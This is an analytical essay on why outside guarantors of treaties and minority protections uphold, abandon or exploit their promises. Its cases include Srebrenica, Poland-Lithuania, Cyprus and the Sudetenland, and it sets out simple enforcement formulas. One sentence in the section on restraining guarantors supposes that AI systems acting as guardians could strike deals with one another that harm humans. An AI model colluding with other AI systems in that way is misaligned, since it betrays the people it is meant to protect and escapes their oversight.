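Sharing the cost among several guarantors can make enforcement worthwhile, but it also gives each of them a reason to leave it to the others. Suppose that three guarantors each value the outcome at 4, after allowing for the chance of failure, and that action costs 6. None will act alone, because it would lose 2. If all three split the cost equally, each pays 2 and gains 2. But if one stays out while the other two pay 3 each, it gets the full 4 without paying anything, and the other two still gain 1 each. Each guarantor therefore has a reason to hold back and hope that the others go ahead, and if all three do so, nobody acts.

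This is free-riding, and it does not depend on the treaty's wording. A collective guarantee like Luxembourg's only adds a legal excuse.

Olson and Zeckhauser's *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) explains why the largest member of an alliance tends to pay more than its share. Deterring an attack protects every member, whether or not it paid, so each spends less as its allies spend more. In the simplest version of the model, a large country buys as much defence as it would have bought alone, and its small ally buys none. In 1964 the United States spent 9 per cent of its national product on defence, while Belgium spent 3.7 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. In the example above, a guarantor that valued the outcome at 7 would act alone and the others would ride free. A beneficiary may therefore be safer with one strongly interested guarantor than with three moderately interested ones.

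Later evidence on alliances is mixed. Portugal spent 7.7 per cent in 1964, which Zeckhauser attributes to the private benefit it got from holding its colonies. *Lumpy Goods and Cheap Riders* reviewed the evidence against the theory and found that, after more than twenty years, it was still unclear what that evidence meant. PoliSciData's *Free-Riding in Alliances* summarises a study of 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007, which found little sign that economically small members free-ride. But these findings concern military budgets, which governments set for many reasons. Governments are probably more tempted to wait for others when deciding whether to send soldiers into a particular war.

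### Bosnia's safe areas

Bosnia helps show the cost of enforcement because the parties changed little between 1993 and 1995, while enforcement went from weak to overwhelming. The obligor was the Bosnian Serb leadership under Radovan Karadžić and his general, Ratko Mladić. The beneficiaries were mostly Bosniacs, or Bosnian Muslims, and the main guarantors were the Western powers, acting through the United Nations and NATO.

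In April 1993 Serb forces were about to take Srebrenica, a besieged town in eastern Bosnia. The Security Council declared it a "safe area" and soon added five other places, including Sarajevo. Meanwhile Bosniac commanders agreed with Mladić to give their weapons to the UN force, UNPROFOR, in return for a ceasefire. Under a second agreement, the Serbs were to withdraw their heavy weapons later. The Bosniacs handed over some weapons, many of them useless, but the Serbs never withdrew their heavy weapons.

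In June the Council gave UNPROFOR the task of deterring attacks on the safe areas. Kofi Annan, who had headed UN peacekeeping for much of the war, reviewed the policy as Secretary-General in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to General Assembly resolution 53/35* (1999) and pointed out that the June resolution avoided the words "protect" and "defend".

UNPROFOR's commander estimated that he needed about 34,000 more troops to deter attacks by strength. The Council instead approved a "light option" of 7,600, which relied on the threat of air strikes. At first, none of the resolution's five sponsors (France, Russia, Spain, Britain and the United States) offered extra soldiers. Nearly seven months later, according to the United Nations report, fewer than 3,000 of the 7,600 had arrived. Sweden would not let its battalion go to Srebrenica. Several Muslim countries offered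 large contingents, but UN officials doubted that the Serbs would accept them, and Pakistan and Bangladesh could not equip the soldiers they had offered.

This looks like free-riding, but the risks also fell unevenly. The United States, which had no combat troops on the ground, wanted to lift the arms embargo on Bosnia and bomb the Serbs. Britain and France, whose soldiers there were exposed to Serb retaliation, resisted the plan. The governments disagreed about the method partly because each method put the burden on different countries.

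In late May 1995, after Serb forces ignored an ultimatum about heavy weapons around Sarajevo, NATO aircraft bombed ammunition bunkers on two successive days. The Serbs seized or trapped more than 400 UN personnel and handcuffed some to possible targets. The bombing stopped, and Yasushi Akashi, the senior UN official in the region, instructed commanders to put the safety of their personnel ahead of the mandate for the time being. The UN had stationed many of the seized and trapped personnel in Serb-held territory to monitor the weapons, so the monitoring had made enforcement more dangerous for its personnel.

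The Serbs released the last hostages on 18 June and attacked Srebrenica on 6 July. The Dutch battalion there had about 150 fighting men, facing some 2,000 Serb soldiers with tanks and artillery. Its commander repeatedly asked for air support, but his superiors refused or delayed, and some of his requests may never have reached them. When the Bosniacs asked for their weapons back, UNPROFOR refused because it considered defending the town its own job. On 11 July NATO aircraft bombed Serb vehicles, but the Serbs threatened to kill their Dutch prisoners, and the attacks stopped. The town fell that day. Over the following days Serb forces killed about 8,000 men and boys.

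UNPROFOR had collected the defenders' weapons and refused to return them, so it had taken on more than the resolution required. The guarantee was abandoned when it was tested.

### What changed in the summer of 1995

Ten days after the fall of Srebrenica, ministers met in London and warned the Serbs that an attack on Goražde, another safe area, would bring a "substantial and decisive response". NATO later extended the threat to Sarajevo, Tuzla and Bihać. The threat never covered Žepa, which was already under attack when the ministers met and fell within days.

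On 28 August a mortar round killed 37 people in and around a Sarajevo market. NATO began bombing on 30 August and flew more than 3,000 sorties before the campaign formally ended on 21 September. A new, mainly British and French force also fired heavy guns at Serb positions. The Serbs threatened massive retaliation but only shot down one French aircraft and fired a few rounds at UN positions, which hurt nobody.

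Every term in the enforcement condition had changed. The cost of acting fell because UNPROFOR had spent two months removing soldiers from places where the Serbs could capture them. On the day of the market attack, a UN unit was still crossing Serb-held territory on its way out of Goražde. UNPROFOR's commander in Bosnia, the British general Rupert Smith, did not tell Mladić that his experts blamed the Serbs for the attack, and the unit left the country safely that evening.

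The chance of success rose because Croatian and Bosnian government forces were fighting the Serbs on the ground. In early August Croatia destroyed the breakaway Serb state on its own territory, and Croatian and Bosnian government forces then advanced in western Bosnia. The share of Bosnia held by the Serbs fell from about 70 per cent in late July to about 49 per cent by 22 September. The guarantors did not have to supply this infantry, but civilians suffered. About 200,000 Serbs fled Croatia during the first offensive and its aftermath.

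Standing aside had also become riskier. Srebrenica had humiliated the governments concerned, and the United States had promised to help UNPROFOR leave if the mission collapsed, so Washington could no longer assume that doing nothing would keep its troops at home. Ivo Daalder, who worked on Bosnia at the National Security Council, describes in *Getting to Dayton* (2000) how this promise could have put some 20,000 American soldiers into Bosnia to cover a retreat.

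Some invented numbers show how these changes could work together. Let S + R be 6 throughout, and suppose that before the summer p is 0.3 and C is 4. The left side is 1.8, which is less than C, so the guarantors stay out. If only C falls, to 2, the left side is still too small. If only p rises, to 0.6, the left side is 3.6, still less than 4. If both change, 3.6 exceeds 2 and the guarantors act, even though S + R has not increased. In the real summer, too much changed in too few weeks for anyone to say which change was decisive.

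The Dayton agreement, signed on 14 December 1995, brought in a NATO-led force of about 60,000, including some 20,000 Americans, with authority to compel compliance. Governments that had been unwilling to send 34,000 extra troops in 1993 now supplied a far stronger force. One reason is that all sides had agreed to let the soldiers in, whereas in 1993 they would have entered a war. The force separated the armies, and the fighting did not resume.

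The force had an easier task than its size suggests, because the Serbs had less to gain by breaking the settlement. The settlement left them with 49 per cent of Bosnia, including Srebrenica, whose Bosniac population they had already killed or expelled. NATO also avoided some of the harder parts of enforcement. At first it made little effort to arrest Karadžić and Mladić, whom a UN tribunal had indicted, and they remained free until 2008 and 2011 respectively.

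### Paying in advance

A guarantor that might be deterred by the losses it would face once a breach occurs can try to commit itself beforehand, for example with a tripwire. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling described the American garrison in West Berlin as one. The garrison could not have held the city, but the deaths of its soldiers would have made it almost impossible for the United States to stay out of the war.

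The soldiers in Bosnia were in some ways equally exposed, but they had the opposite effect, partly because the Serbs took them alive. A government whose soldiers are captured has a reason to wait, since the captor can still kill them, whereas it would have a reason to fight if they were already dead. The governments also had less at stake. The United States believed that losing Berlin would endanger its whole position in Europe, and no contributor to UNPROFOR thought that about Srebrenica. In Rwanda, the killing of ten soldiers was enough to make Belgium leave.

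When a guarantor approves action in advance, which Walter counts as a signal of resolve, it has one less decision to make when a breach occurs. Under the 1993 arrangements, the UN Secretary-General had to authorise the first use of air power, and UN and NATO commanders had to agree to each strike. After the London meeting, NATO's governments authorised strikes for as long as the commanders thought necessary, and the Secretary-General delegated his authority to the UN force commander. On 28 August that commander was away and Smith held the authority. He used it without consulting his superiors or any government with troops in Bosnia, and UN headquarters learned of his decision six hours later.

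Automatic penalties go further, because they take effect unless somebody stops them, as the reimposed sanctions on Iran did. But they need a trigger that governments cannot reinterpret. Under Article 16 of the League's Covenant, members were supposed to immediately end all trade with any member that went to war in breach of its obligations. In 1921 the League's Assembly decided that each member could judge for itself whether a breach had occurred. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the members imposed only partial sanctions, which excluded oil.

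A precise trigger may invite attacks just below it. For this reason, UNPROFOR's commander refused in 1993 to publish the level of casualties that would bring air strikes. Someone also has to determine quickly who is to blame. After a mortar round killed 68 people in the same Sarajevo market in February 1994, the first UN investigation suggested that the Bosnian government's side might have fired it. Later analysis contradicted this, but by then an automatic penalty might have fallen on the side it was meant to protect.

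Some statistical evidence supports commitments of this kind. *External Intervention in Civil Wars* (2022), a doctoral thesis at King's College London on wars that began between 1940 and 2007, found that troops with a mandate to intervene protect a peace agreement better than a promise does. As with Dwyer's finding, however, guarantors may tend to send troops to the easier cases.

The main objection to all these devices is that they expose the guarantor to more danger, so governments will offer fewer guarantees. Suppose a guarantor would lose 3 units, in stake and reputation, by standing aside when tested, and 10 by fighting. If it makes a loose promise, would stand aside, and faces a 20 per cent chance of a test, its expected loss is 0.6. A tripwire commits it to fight but makes a test less likely. If the chance falls to 5 per cent, the expected loss is 0.5, and the tripwire is slightly better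 for the guarantor. If it falls only to 10 per cent, the expected loss is 1, and a cautious government will prefer a loose promise or none at all.

The Council might well have passed nothing in June 1993 if the resolution had bound its sponsors to send 34,000 troops. But that might not have been worse for Srebrenica. That April the UN refugee chief, Sadako Ogata, had told the Council that it could either turn the town into a protected area, with far more aid and a larger international presence, or organise a large-scale evacuation. The Council rejected evacuation, which the Bosnian government also opposed, and then supplied only a small part of the protection. The British representative treated arming the Bosniacs as an alternative to safe areas, so the weak guarantee also made it easier to keep the arms embargo.

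The weak guarantee probably saved lives at first. Council members who visited the town in April 1993 estimated that it held 25,000 people, and thought the Serbs would probably have massacred them without the disarmament agreement. An evacuation would have required the Serbs to let people through. They did so at Žepa in July 1995, where almost 5,000 civilians reached government territory with UN soldiers on their buses, but Serb troops still took 36 people off one bus.

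## Guarantors who used the guarantee for themselves

At Srebrenica the guarantors did too little, but a guarantor can also actively use its promise against the beneficiary. The beneficiary then faces a guarantor that has no guarantor above it and is usually stronger than the obligor, which the beneficiary would have faced if it had been abandoned.

A guarantor shows signs of exploiting its guarantee when it continues to intervene after the obligor has given way, or demands things the promise never mentioned. Mixed motives alone are not exploitation. Britain fought for Belgium in 1914 partly for its own safety, but the Belgians also wanted the German army out.

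The compliance condition applies here with the guarantor in the obligor's place. A guarantor turns the promise to its own use when

B > q × D

where B is what it gains by doing so, q is the chance that other powers punish it, and D is what it loses if they do. Suppose that B is 4 and D is 10. If q is 0.3, the expected penalty is 3 and the guarantor helps itself. If q is 0.5, the expected penalty is 5 and it refrains. The qualities that make a guarantor effective can make exploitation more likely. A larger stake in the beneficiary's country tends to raise B, and greater military strength tends to lower q.

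### Poland-Lithuania, 1768 to 1772

In the 1760s the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth was a large, weak state. Its nobles elected the king, and a single deputy's veto could end a session of its parliament, the Sejm. Catholic nobles had shut Protestants and Orthodox Christians, known as dissenters, out of public office. They also pressed Orthodox parishes to join the Uniate Church, which kept eastern rites but obeyed the pope. Russia had the right, under a 1686 treaty, to protect the Orthodox.

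Catherine II of Russia helped put her former lover, Stanisław Poniatowski, on the Polish throne in 1764. Two years later she demanded that the Sejm restore the dissenters' rights. *Epilogue*, a history chapter on Russia and the dissenters, describes how her minister Nikita Panin explained this policy to the Russian ambassador, Nikolai Repnin, in August 1767. Panin wanted a reliable party in Polish politics that would always be too weak to do without Russian protection. He did not want the dissenters to flourish, because Protestantism might educate the Poles and lead them to strengthen their state, and a thriving Orthodox community might attract runaway Russian peasants.

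Vattel's rule that a guarantor may not intervene unless asked gave Poland little protection, because Russia arranged for people to ask. It paid for leagues of dissenting nobles at Slutsk and Thorn, whose founding acts had 253 and 227 signatures. It also backed a league of more than 70,000 Catholic nobles who opposed the king's reforms. Russian troops surrounded Warsaw, and in October 1767 they arrested two bishops and two other leading opponents and sent them to Russia.

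On 5 March 1768, the Sejm ratified a treaty in which Russia guaranteed the Commonwealth's form of government, including the veto that kept the state weak. The Commonwealth had supposedly requested this guarantee. Each country also guaranteed the other's European territory forever.

The dissenters gained a great deal on paper, including freedom of worship, access to every office and a mixed court for religious disputes, but the court never sat. The treaty also made it a crime to leave the Catholic Church, so Uniates could not return to Orthodoxy. Orthodox leaders had lobbied until the last minute for the right to return, but Russia had not supported them.

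Catholic nobles who rejected the treaty formed an armed league at Bar and fought the Russians until 1772. Historians have often blamed this war, together with Prussia's desire for Polish land, for the First Partition. Dukwicz (2011), in *The Internal Situation in the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth (1769–1771)*, gives more weight to the king's role. The king and his uncles, the Czartoryskis, used the crisis to ask Russia to withdraw part of its guarantee, and Catherine refused. In June 1770 Russia ordered its troops to ravage the estates of its political opponents, chiefly the Czartoryskis. That October it told Prussia it was ready to drop its guarantee of Polish territory.

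In August 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria agreed to take about 30 per cent of the Commonwealth. Dukwicz concludes that the partition was a punishment for the king's attempt to loosen Russian control. No document records the decision to partition, and she infers its date from changes in the diplomatic letters. A new settlement in 1775, which Russia also guaranteed, barred dissenters from the senate again.

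Russia probably signed the treaty of 1768 to control all of Poland rather than to take land, and it turned to partition when its control slipped. A guarantor like this can look harmless as long as the beneficiary does what the guarantor wants.

### Cyprus, 1960 to 1974

When Cyprus became independent from Britain in 1960, nearly four-fifths of its people were Greek Cypriots and about 18 per cent were Turkish Cypriots. The constitution gave the Turkish Cypriot vice-president a veto over some laws, and tax laws needed a separate majority among each community's deputies. Under the Treaty of Guarantee, Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the island's independence and constitution. The treaty ruled out both partition and union with another state.

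Article IV required the guarantors to consult one another after a breach. If they could not act together, each could act alone with the "sole aim" of restoring "the state of affairs created by the present Treaty". The article did not mention military force or appoint anyone to judge whether a guarantor had kept to that aim.

In November 1963 the president, Archbishop Makarios, proposed removing the vetoes. Fighting broke out in December, Turkish Cypriots left the government, and about 25,000 of them fled into enclaves. British troops policed a ceasefire, but the guarantors did not restore the constitution. Turkey prepared to land troops in June 1964 but gave up the plan after US President Lyndon Johnson warned that NATO might not defend Turkey if the Soviet Union responded.

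On 15 July 1974 the military government of Greece, a guarantor, used the Cypriot National Guard, which Greek officers commanded, to overthrow Makarios. The new president favoured union with Greece. The Turkish prime minister, Bülent Ecevit, flew to London to propose joint action, but Britain declined, although it had troops and bases on the island. Turkish forces landed on 20 July. Within three days both the Greek military government and the regime it had installed in Cyprus had collapsed.

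Turkey then demanded a separate zone for the Turkish Cypriots, and when talks in Geneva failed it launched a second offensive on 14 August, which left it holding about 36 per cent of the island. At least 160,000 Greek Cypriots lost their homes. On the day the offensive began, Greek Cypriot gunmen killed about 200 Turkish Cypriots in villages that the Turkish army had not reached.

Turkey argued that the right to take action under Article IV must include force, since protests seldom undo a coup. Its critics reply that the UN Charter's ban on the use of force overrides any such right. The lawyer Frank Hoffmeister notes that almost all writers on the question consider the invasion illegal. Even if Turkey's reading is right, the second offensive is hard to defend, because the coup had already failed and the treaty forbade partition. In 1983 Turkish Cypriot leaders declared an independent state,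 which only Turkey recognises, and the Security Council called the declaration incompatible with the treaty.

In 1974 Greece organised the breach, Britain stood aside, and Turkey enforced the guarantee in July, then exploited it in August to impose partition. Many Turkish Cypriots, who had lived in enclaves for years, regard the landing as a rescue, and the two communities have seldom killed each other since. Turkey's defenders can also say that the constitution had broken down in 1963, so there was nothing left to restore. But the treaty gave no guarantor the right to impose partition, even if it thought restoration was impossible.

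### The Sudeten claim of 1938

Nazi Germany claimed to protect the about three million Germans in Czechoslovakia, though it was not their guarantor. The League of Nations guaranteed their rights under a 1919 treaty, and Germany had left the League. The minority's grievances were partly real, since the Depression had hit the German-speaking industrial districts especially hard.

Secretly funded by Berlin, Konrad Henlein's Sudeten German Party won about two-thirds of the ethnic German vote in Czechoslovakia in 1935. In March 1938 Henlein met Hitler and summed up the agreed tactics: "We must always demand so much that we can never be satisfied." In September President Edvard Beneš offered nearly everything the party had asked for in April. Its leaders used a clash between police and demonstrators as an excuse to suspend the talks. Hitler had told his generals in May that he meant to destroy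 Czechoslovakia, so no concession to the minority could have satisfied him.

At Munich, Britain, France and Italy agreed that Germany should have the border districts, where Czechoslovakia had built its main fortifications. Britain and France offered to guarantee what was left. When German troops occupied Prague the following March, Neville Chamberlain told the Commons that the guarantee no longer applied because Slovakia's declaration of independence had ended the Czechoslovak state. After the war, Czechoslovakia expelled most of its Germans, the supposed beneficiaries of the Munich agreement.

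### Moral hazard

Hitler encouraged the Sudeten party deliberately, but a protector can also make a minority bolder without intending to. Economists use the term *moral hazard* for the tendency of people protected against a loss to take more risks, as when a driver with theft insurance parks on a dangerous street.

Russia's protection of the Orthodox seems to have had this effect in Polish Ukraine. According to *Epilogue*, an Orthodox bishop assured his flock in June 1767 that Russia would spare neither strength nor cost on their behalf. The next year Cossacks and peasants, stirred up by a forged manifesto in Catherine's name, rose against their Polish landlords and massacred thousands at Uman. The Polish king put the dead at 15,000 nobles and more than 30,000 Jews, though he must have been guessing. Catherine disowned the rebels and her troops crushed them.

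The best-known modern version of the argument is Kuperman's *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* (2008). He argues that states usually commit mass killings in retaliation for a rebellion, and that the hope of foreign rescue makes rebellion more attractive. Some rebels are merely reckless, while others deliberately provoke attacks on their own people to bring in outsiders. Foreign help often comes too late to save the civilians.

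An invented example shows why even a faint hope can matter. Suppose a minority values a successful rebellion at 10 and would lose 4 if it failed. With a 10 per cent chance of success, rebellion is worth 1 − 3.6, or −2.6, so the minority stays quiet. If the prospect of outside help raises the chance to 30 per cent, rebellion is worth 3 − 2.8, or 0.2, so the minority rebels even though it will still fail seven times out of ten.

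Kuperman tested this on Bosnia and Kosovo, mainly by interviewing at least a dozen leaders on the rebel side in each. In February and March 1992 the European Community proposed dividing Bosnia into ethnic cantons before it left Yugoslavia. The Muslim cantons would have covered 44 per cent of the territory, matching the Muslims' share of the population. Muslim leaders accepted the framework twice and withdrew within days each time. They knew they were too weak to defend themselves, and most expected the Serbs to attack if Bosnia seceded. Kuperman concludes that they went ahead with secession because they expected foreign help.

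Kuperman's evidence also supports another explanation. One faction rejected the cantons because it feared that Serbia and Croatia would use them as a starting point for ethnic cleansing. That is a commitment problem, and it would have existed without any hope of rescue. Kuperman replies that the largest faction believed the cantons would be safe but wanted to govern all of Bosnia. He may be right, but he relied heavily on politicians' recollections years later, and he chose two cases in which a rebellion had occurred. He presents them as illustrations and leaves testing on more cases to later research.

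Other scholars doubt how far the argument applies. The political scientist Jon Western disputes the claim that victims usually provoked the killing. *Gambling on Humanitarian Intervention* (Crawford and Kuperman, 2006) includes sceptics who explain the violence in other ways, and *Some Caution, Please* (Bilkova, 2012) urges care in borrowing the concept of moral hazard from insurance. *On the Limits of Moral Hazard* (Bellamy and Williams, 2012) argued that rebellion and mass killing had not become more common as the idea of a duty to intervene spread.

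Rupen Cetinyan raised a more basic objection in *Ethnic Bargaining in the Shadow of Third-Party Intervention* (2002). A government can anticipate outside help as well as the minority can, so it should offer better terms. In the example above, a concession worth 0.5 would keep the peace. Outside support should therefore change what a minority gets, but not how often it fights. Cetinyan found support for this in data on minorities around the world.

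The objection works only if both sides agree on how likely outside help is and the government can be trusted to keep its concessions. The two sides' estimates may differ widely. Kuperman adds that the prospect of intervention may even lead a government to crush a rebellion faster, before outsiders can arrive.

Erin Jenne argues in *Ethnic Bargaining* (2007) that minority leaders raise their demands when they believe an outside patron supports them, even if the government is conciliatory, and lower them when the support fades. The Sudeten Germans are one of her main cases. Two of their parties joined the Czechoslovak government in 1926, when Germany showed little interest in changing the border, but most Sudeten Germans turned to Henlein after Hitler came to power. The Depression also began in between, so German support was not the only thing that had changed. A kin state can also encourage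 moderation, as Austria did in South Tyrol by pressing for autonomy rather than territory.

A guarantor risks encouraging people it has no intention of rescuing. A precise promise reduces this risk because beneficiaries can see what it does not cover. Guarantors prefer vague assurances, which are more likely to mislead.

### What restrains a guarantor

Rivalry among several guarantors can prevent any one from exploiting the beneficiary. When Britain, France and Russia intervened in the Greek revolt of the 1820s, none of them wanted another to control the new state. Krasner and Froats note that its first king was a Bavarian prince without close ties to any of the three. By contrast, a treaty of 1774 had let Russia speak for all Christians in the Ottoman Empire. Krasner and Froats conclude that European monarchs used such rights cynically, when it served other purposes.

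Rivals raise q, the chance that a self-serving guarantor suffers for its conduct. But they also raise C, the cost of enforcement, because they may oppose an honest rescue too. If p × (S + R) is 4, a guarantor acts when its cost is 2, but not when a suspicious rival raises that cost to 5. The Armenians went without rescue in the 1890s, when Britain could not act without risking war with Russia.

Rivals can also agree to divide the gains from exploiting a weaker party. In 1769 and 1770 Prussia and Austria discussed how to limit Russia's power in Poland. Partition eased the tension by giving all three Polish land. Several AI systems acting as guardians would pose the same risk if they could make deals with one another that harm humans.

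Requiring prior authorisation from a wider body, such as the UN Security Council, makes it harder for a guarantor to invent a pretext. It may also reduce moral hazard, because rebels cannot count on the Council to agree. However, people in real danger cannot count on its agreement either. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without the Council's approval because it expected Russia to veto the action.

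A limited mandate restrains a guarantor only if somebody can enforce the limit. In March 2011 the UN Security Council authorised states to protect civilians in Libya, and by October the rebels, with NATO's air support, had overthrown and killed Muammar Qaddafi. The Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya*, a brief based on Kuperman's research, argues that NATO mainly sought to overthrow him, even if that meant more harm to Libyans. NATO's members said that civilians would not be safe while he ruled. The brief's claim that Qaddafi did not target civilians conflicts with a UN inquiry's finding that his forces had committed crimes against humanity. Russia cited Libya when it and China vetoed a resolution on Syria that October, so the belief that NATO had stretched its mandate also harmed people in Syria.

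*Why R2P Backfires* proposes that outsiders do nothing that helps rebels unless the state has targeted civilians. This would discourage reckless rebellions, but the guarantor would have to wait until the killing had started. In Bosnia, Serb forces killed thousands and displaced hundreds of thousands within weeks.

A compromise would let a guarantor act at once but require it to leave after a fixed period unless a wider body voted for it to stay. In Cyprus, this rule would have allowed the July landing and prohibited a permanent occupation, but somebody would still have had to make Turkey leave. On the day of the landing, the Security Council called for foreign troops to withdraw. The United States Congress imposed an arms embargo on Turkey in 1975 but lifted it in 1978, while Turkish troops were still on the island.

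## The cases compared and the statistical record

In 1974 Turkey had a strong interest in Cyprus, an army about 70 kilometres away and rivals who did little to stop it. It met every condition for an effective guarantor, yet it imposed the partition that the treaty forbade. Such combinations are hard to see one condition at a time, so the table below compares the main cases.

The marks describe the situation when someone tested the promise.

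- *Interest* is met if the guarantor stood to lose something of its own, apart from its reputation, when the obligor broke its word.
- *Power* is met if the guarantor could bring enough force or pressure to bear at the place of the breach.
- *Standing* is met for a party or a self-governing body, partly met for an informant or for a body that others had shut out of its own institutions, and unmet for an object of protection.
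- *Monitoring* is met if the people who had to decide knew of the breach while they could still act.
- *Cost* is met if the guarantor could act without losing much.

| Case | Interest | Power | Standing | Monitoring | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland-Lithuania, 1768–72 | met | met | partly | met | met | used against the beneficiary |
| Ottoman Armenians, 1878–96 | partly | unmet | unmet | met | unmet | abandoned |
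| Romania's Jews, 1880–1914 | unmet | partly | unmet | met | partly | abandoned |
| Belgium, 1914 | met | partly | met | met | unmet | upheld |
| Luxembourg, 1914 | unmet | unmet | met | met | unmet | abandoned |
| Minorities in Poland, 1920–34 | unmet | partly | partly | partly | partly | mostly abandoned |
| Åland Islands, from 1921 | partly | partly | met | met | partly | never tested |
| Jews in Upper Silesia, 1933–37 | unmet | partly | met | met | met | upheld |
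| Cyprus, 1974 | met | met | partly | met | met | upheld in July, used against the beneficiary in August |
| Rwanda, 1994 | unmet | partly | unmet | partly | unmet | abandoned |
| Srebrenica, July 1995 | partly | unmet | met | met | unmet | abandoned |
| Sarajevo and Goražde, August 1995 | met | met | met | met | met | upheld |
| South Tyrol, 1946–92 | met | unmet | partly, later met | met | partly | kept late; no true guarantor |
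| Ukraine, 2014 | partly | unmet | met | met | unmet | broken; only an assurance |

These marks are judgements, and a reader who knows the cases well could move several of them by a step.

### Which conditions mattered

Guarantors upheld four of the ten tested guarantees, counting Cyprus by what happened in July, and abandoned or mostly abandoned six.

A guarantor seems to need some power at the place of the breach, because no guarantor in these cases kept its promise without it. Partial power was enough in Belgium and Upper Silesia, but in Rwanda a guarantor with partial power still withdrew.

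All four upheld guarantees fully met at least one of two conditions, a strong interest or a bearable cost, and none of the six abandoned ones did. Britain fought for Belgium at enormous cost because it had a strong interest there. The League's members had almost no stake in the Jews of Upper Silesia, but a Council report cost them very little. A strong interest could therefore make up for a high cost, and a low cost for a weak interest, as the enforcement condition, p × (S + R) > C, predicts.

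Inferring that a guarantor cared from the fact that it acted risks circularity, but in some cases the evidence predates the decision. Turkey had prepared to land in Cyprus ten years before it did, and UNPROFOR had moved its soldiers out of reach before NATO bombed the Bosnian Serbs.

The monitoring condition was at least partly met in every case, so the table cannot show whether a guarantee can hold without it. It does show that good information did not make up for guarantors having little interest in acting or having to sacrifice a lot to do so. In four of the six abandoned cases, the guarantors knew all they needed to.

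The effect of standing is harder to judge. Guarantors abandoned all three groups that lacked it, but those guarantors were also uninterested, weak or afraid of the consequences of acting. Luxembourg and Bosnia had governments that could speak for them, but this did not save Luxembourg or Srebrenica. Standing seems to have helped most where the guarantor could act with little effort or risk once somebody forced it to take notice, as in Upper Silesia.

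Poland-Lithuania and Cyprus fit the pattern worst, because their guarantors had a stake in the outcome, were strong and well informed, and had little to lose by acting. The five conditions concern whether a guarantor can and will act, and none of them limits what it does once it intervenes.

### Imposed and agreed promises

Krasner and Froats sort the record by how the obligor came to make its promise, and distinguish four ways.

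- In a *convention*, rulers promise to treat their own subjects in a certain way whatever other rulers do. Human rights treaties are the usual example.
- In a *contract*, each ruler's promise depends on the other ruler keeping his.
- In *coercion*, a stronger state threatens a ruler, who must comply or suffer the penalty and cannot go back to the situation before the threat.
- In *imposition*, the ruler has no real choice. The governments of several new states after the First World War could not have taken power without accepting the minority treaties.

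They argue that coerced and imposed promises to minorities have mostly failed, while contracts and conventions have done better. On their account, outsiders succeed only when they strengthen people inside the promising state who already want the promise kept, out of principle or self-interest. A convention can do this by making it embarrassing for a later government to back out, or by giving individuals a court where they can complain.

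Their best evidence comes from the minority treaties, which had nearly the same wording everywhere and were all supervised by the League. Hungary's leaders favoured the system because many Hungarians lived abroad and minorities made up only about 10 per cent of Hungary's population. Czech leaders hoped their treaty would make pan-German appeals less attractive to the country's Germans. Both countries mostly kept their promises, though Czechoslovakia never fully delivered the autonomy it had promised its Carpathian region. Poland, Romania and Yugoslavia had large minorities at home and relatively few kin abroad. They regarded the treaties as forced on them and complied poorly. Since the guarantor was the same, the difference probably came from inside these states.

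Most cases in the table fit this pattern. The powers imposed the promises to Romania's Jews and to the Armenians, and both failed. Britain, Greece and Turkey settled most of the Cypriot constitution among themselves, and it broke down within four years. Finland and Sweden agreed on the Åland settlement, which has lasted.

Three cases fit the thesis less well. Hitler's government suspended its anti-Jewish laws in Upper Silesia, although it was hardly a willing domestic actor. The convention there was a contract, and Germany had its own minority across the border to protect, so one could argue that self-interest made the government willing. But if self-interest includes fear of retaliation, the thesis amounts to little more than the claim that obligors comply when a breach would leave them worse off.

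Prussia freely agreed to Belgian neutrality in 1839, but Germany invaded Belgium in 1914, so consent at signing is weak evidence of what a later government will want.

The Dayton agreement is the clearest exception. The Bosnian Serbs accepted it after weeks of bombing and heavy losses of territory, and the fighting has not resumed. The outsiders stayed, and a small European force was still in Bosnia thirty years later. Krasner and Froats allow that intervention against an unwilling obligor can work if the outsider keeps watching and keeps its threats believable. They object to imposed promises mostly because outsiders lose interest.

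The compliance condition, with the beneficiary's own penalty K added, shows when a guarantee matters at all. It changes the outcome only when

K < G < K + (m × e × L)

With the earlier figures (a K of 1.5 and an expected penalty from the guarantor of 2), the guarantor changes the outcome only if the obligor would gain between 1.5 and 3.5 from a breach. Czechoslovakia's gain was probably below that range for most of its minorities and Poland's above it, so outside guarantees would look useless in both countries.

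### Walter's civil wars

Walter, by contrast, considers the outside guarantor decisive. Of the forty-one civil wars she studied, seventeen had formal negotiations, meaning face-to-face talks in apparent good faith between sides that could still extract concessions from each other. She counted a settlement as successful if both sides had drafted it, it left the opposition intact and it ended the war for at least five years. All six settlements guaranteed by outsiders succeeded, but only two of the eleven negotiations without a guarantee produced a successful settlement.

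These numbers are small, but the pattern is unlikely to be chance. If six guarantees had been assigned at random among the seventeen negotiations, all six would have gone to the eight successful ones about once in 440 tries.

The two exceptions, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, fit Walter's explanation. Peasant bands and hired tribes had done much of the fighting there, so the leaders could buy loyalty and did not have to disband armies that could attack each other by surprise. Other explanations did worse. Ethnic wars were about as likely as other wars to end in a settlement, and the presence of a mediator made no clear difference. Of these explanations, only a military stalemate helped predict which talks would succeed.

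Walter also found that guarantors could promise less when the settlement gave the weaker side more power of its own. Sudan's rebels had only Haile Selassie's word, the weakest guarantee in the study, but they got a regional government, tax revenue and half the posts in the army's southern command. By contrast, the Lebanese agreements of 1958 and 1976 left the political questions vague and came with 14,000 American and 30,000 Syrian troops respectively. In Nigeria, the government's offer of an amnesty and mostly Ibo police in Ibo areas did not make up for the lack of any outside guarantor, and the Ibo kept fighting.

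Walter's results depend a good deal on how she coded a few cases. She counts Lebanon's 1976 agreement as a success, but most histories date the Lebanese civil war from 1975 to 1990, and Syria, the guarantor, was shelling Christian districts of Beirut in 1978. Sudan's settlement passed the five-year test but collapsed in 1983, after the government had dismantled the south's autonomy. Its guarantor, Haile Selassie, had lost his throne in 1974.

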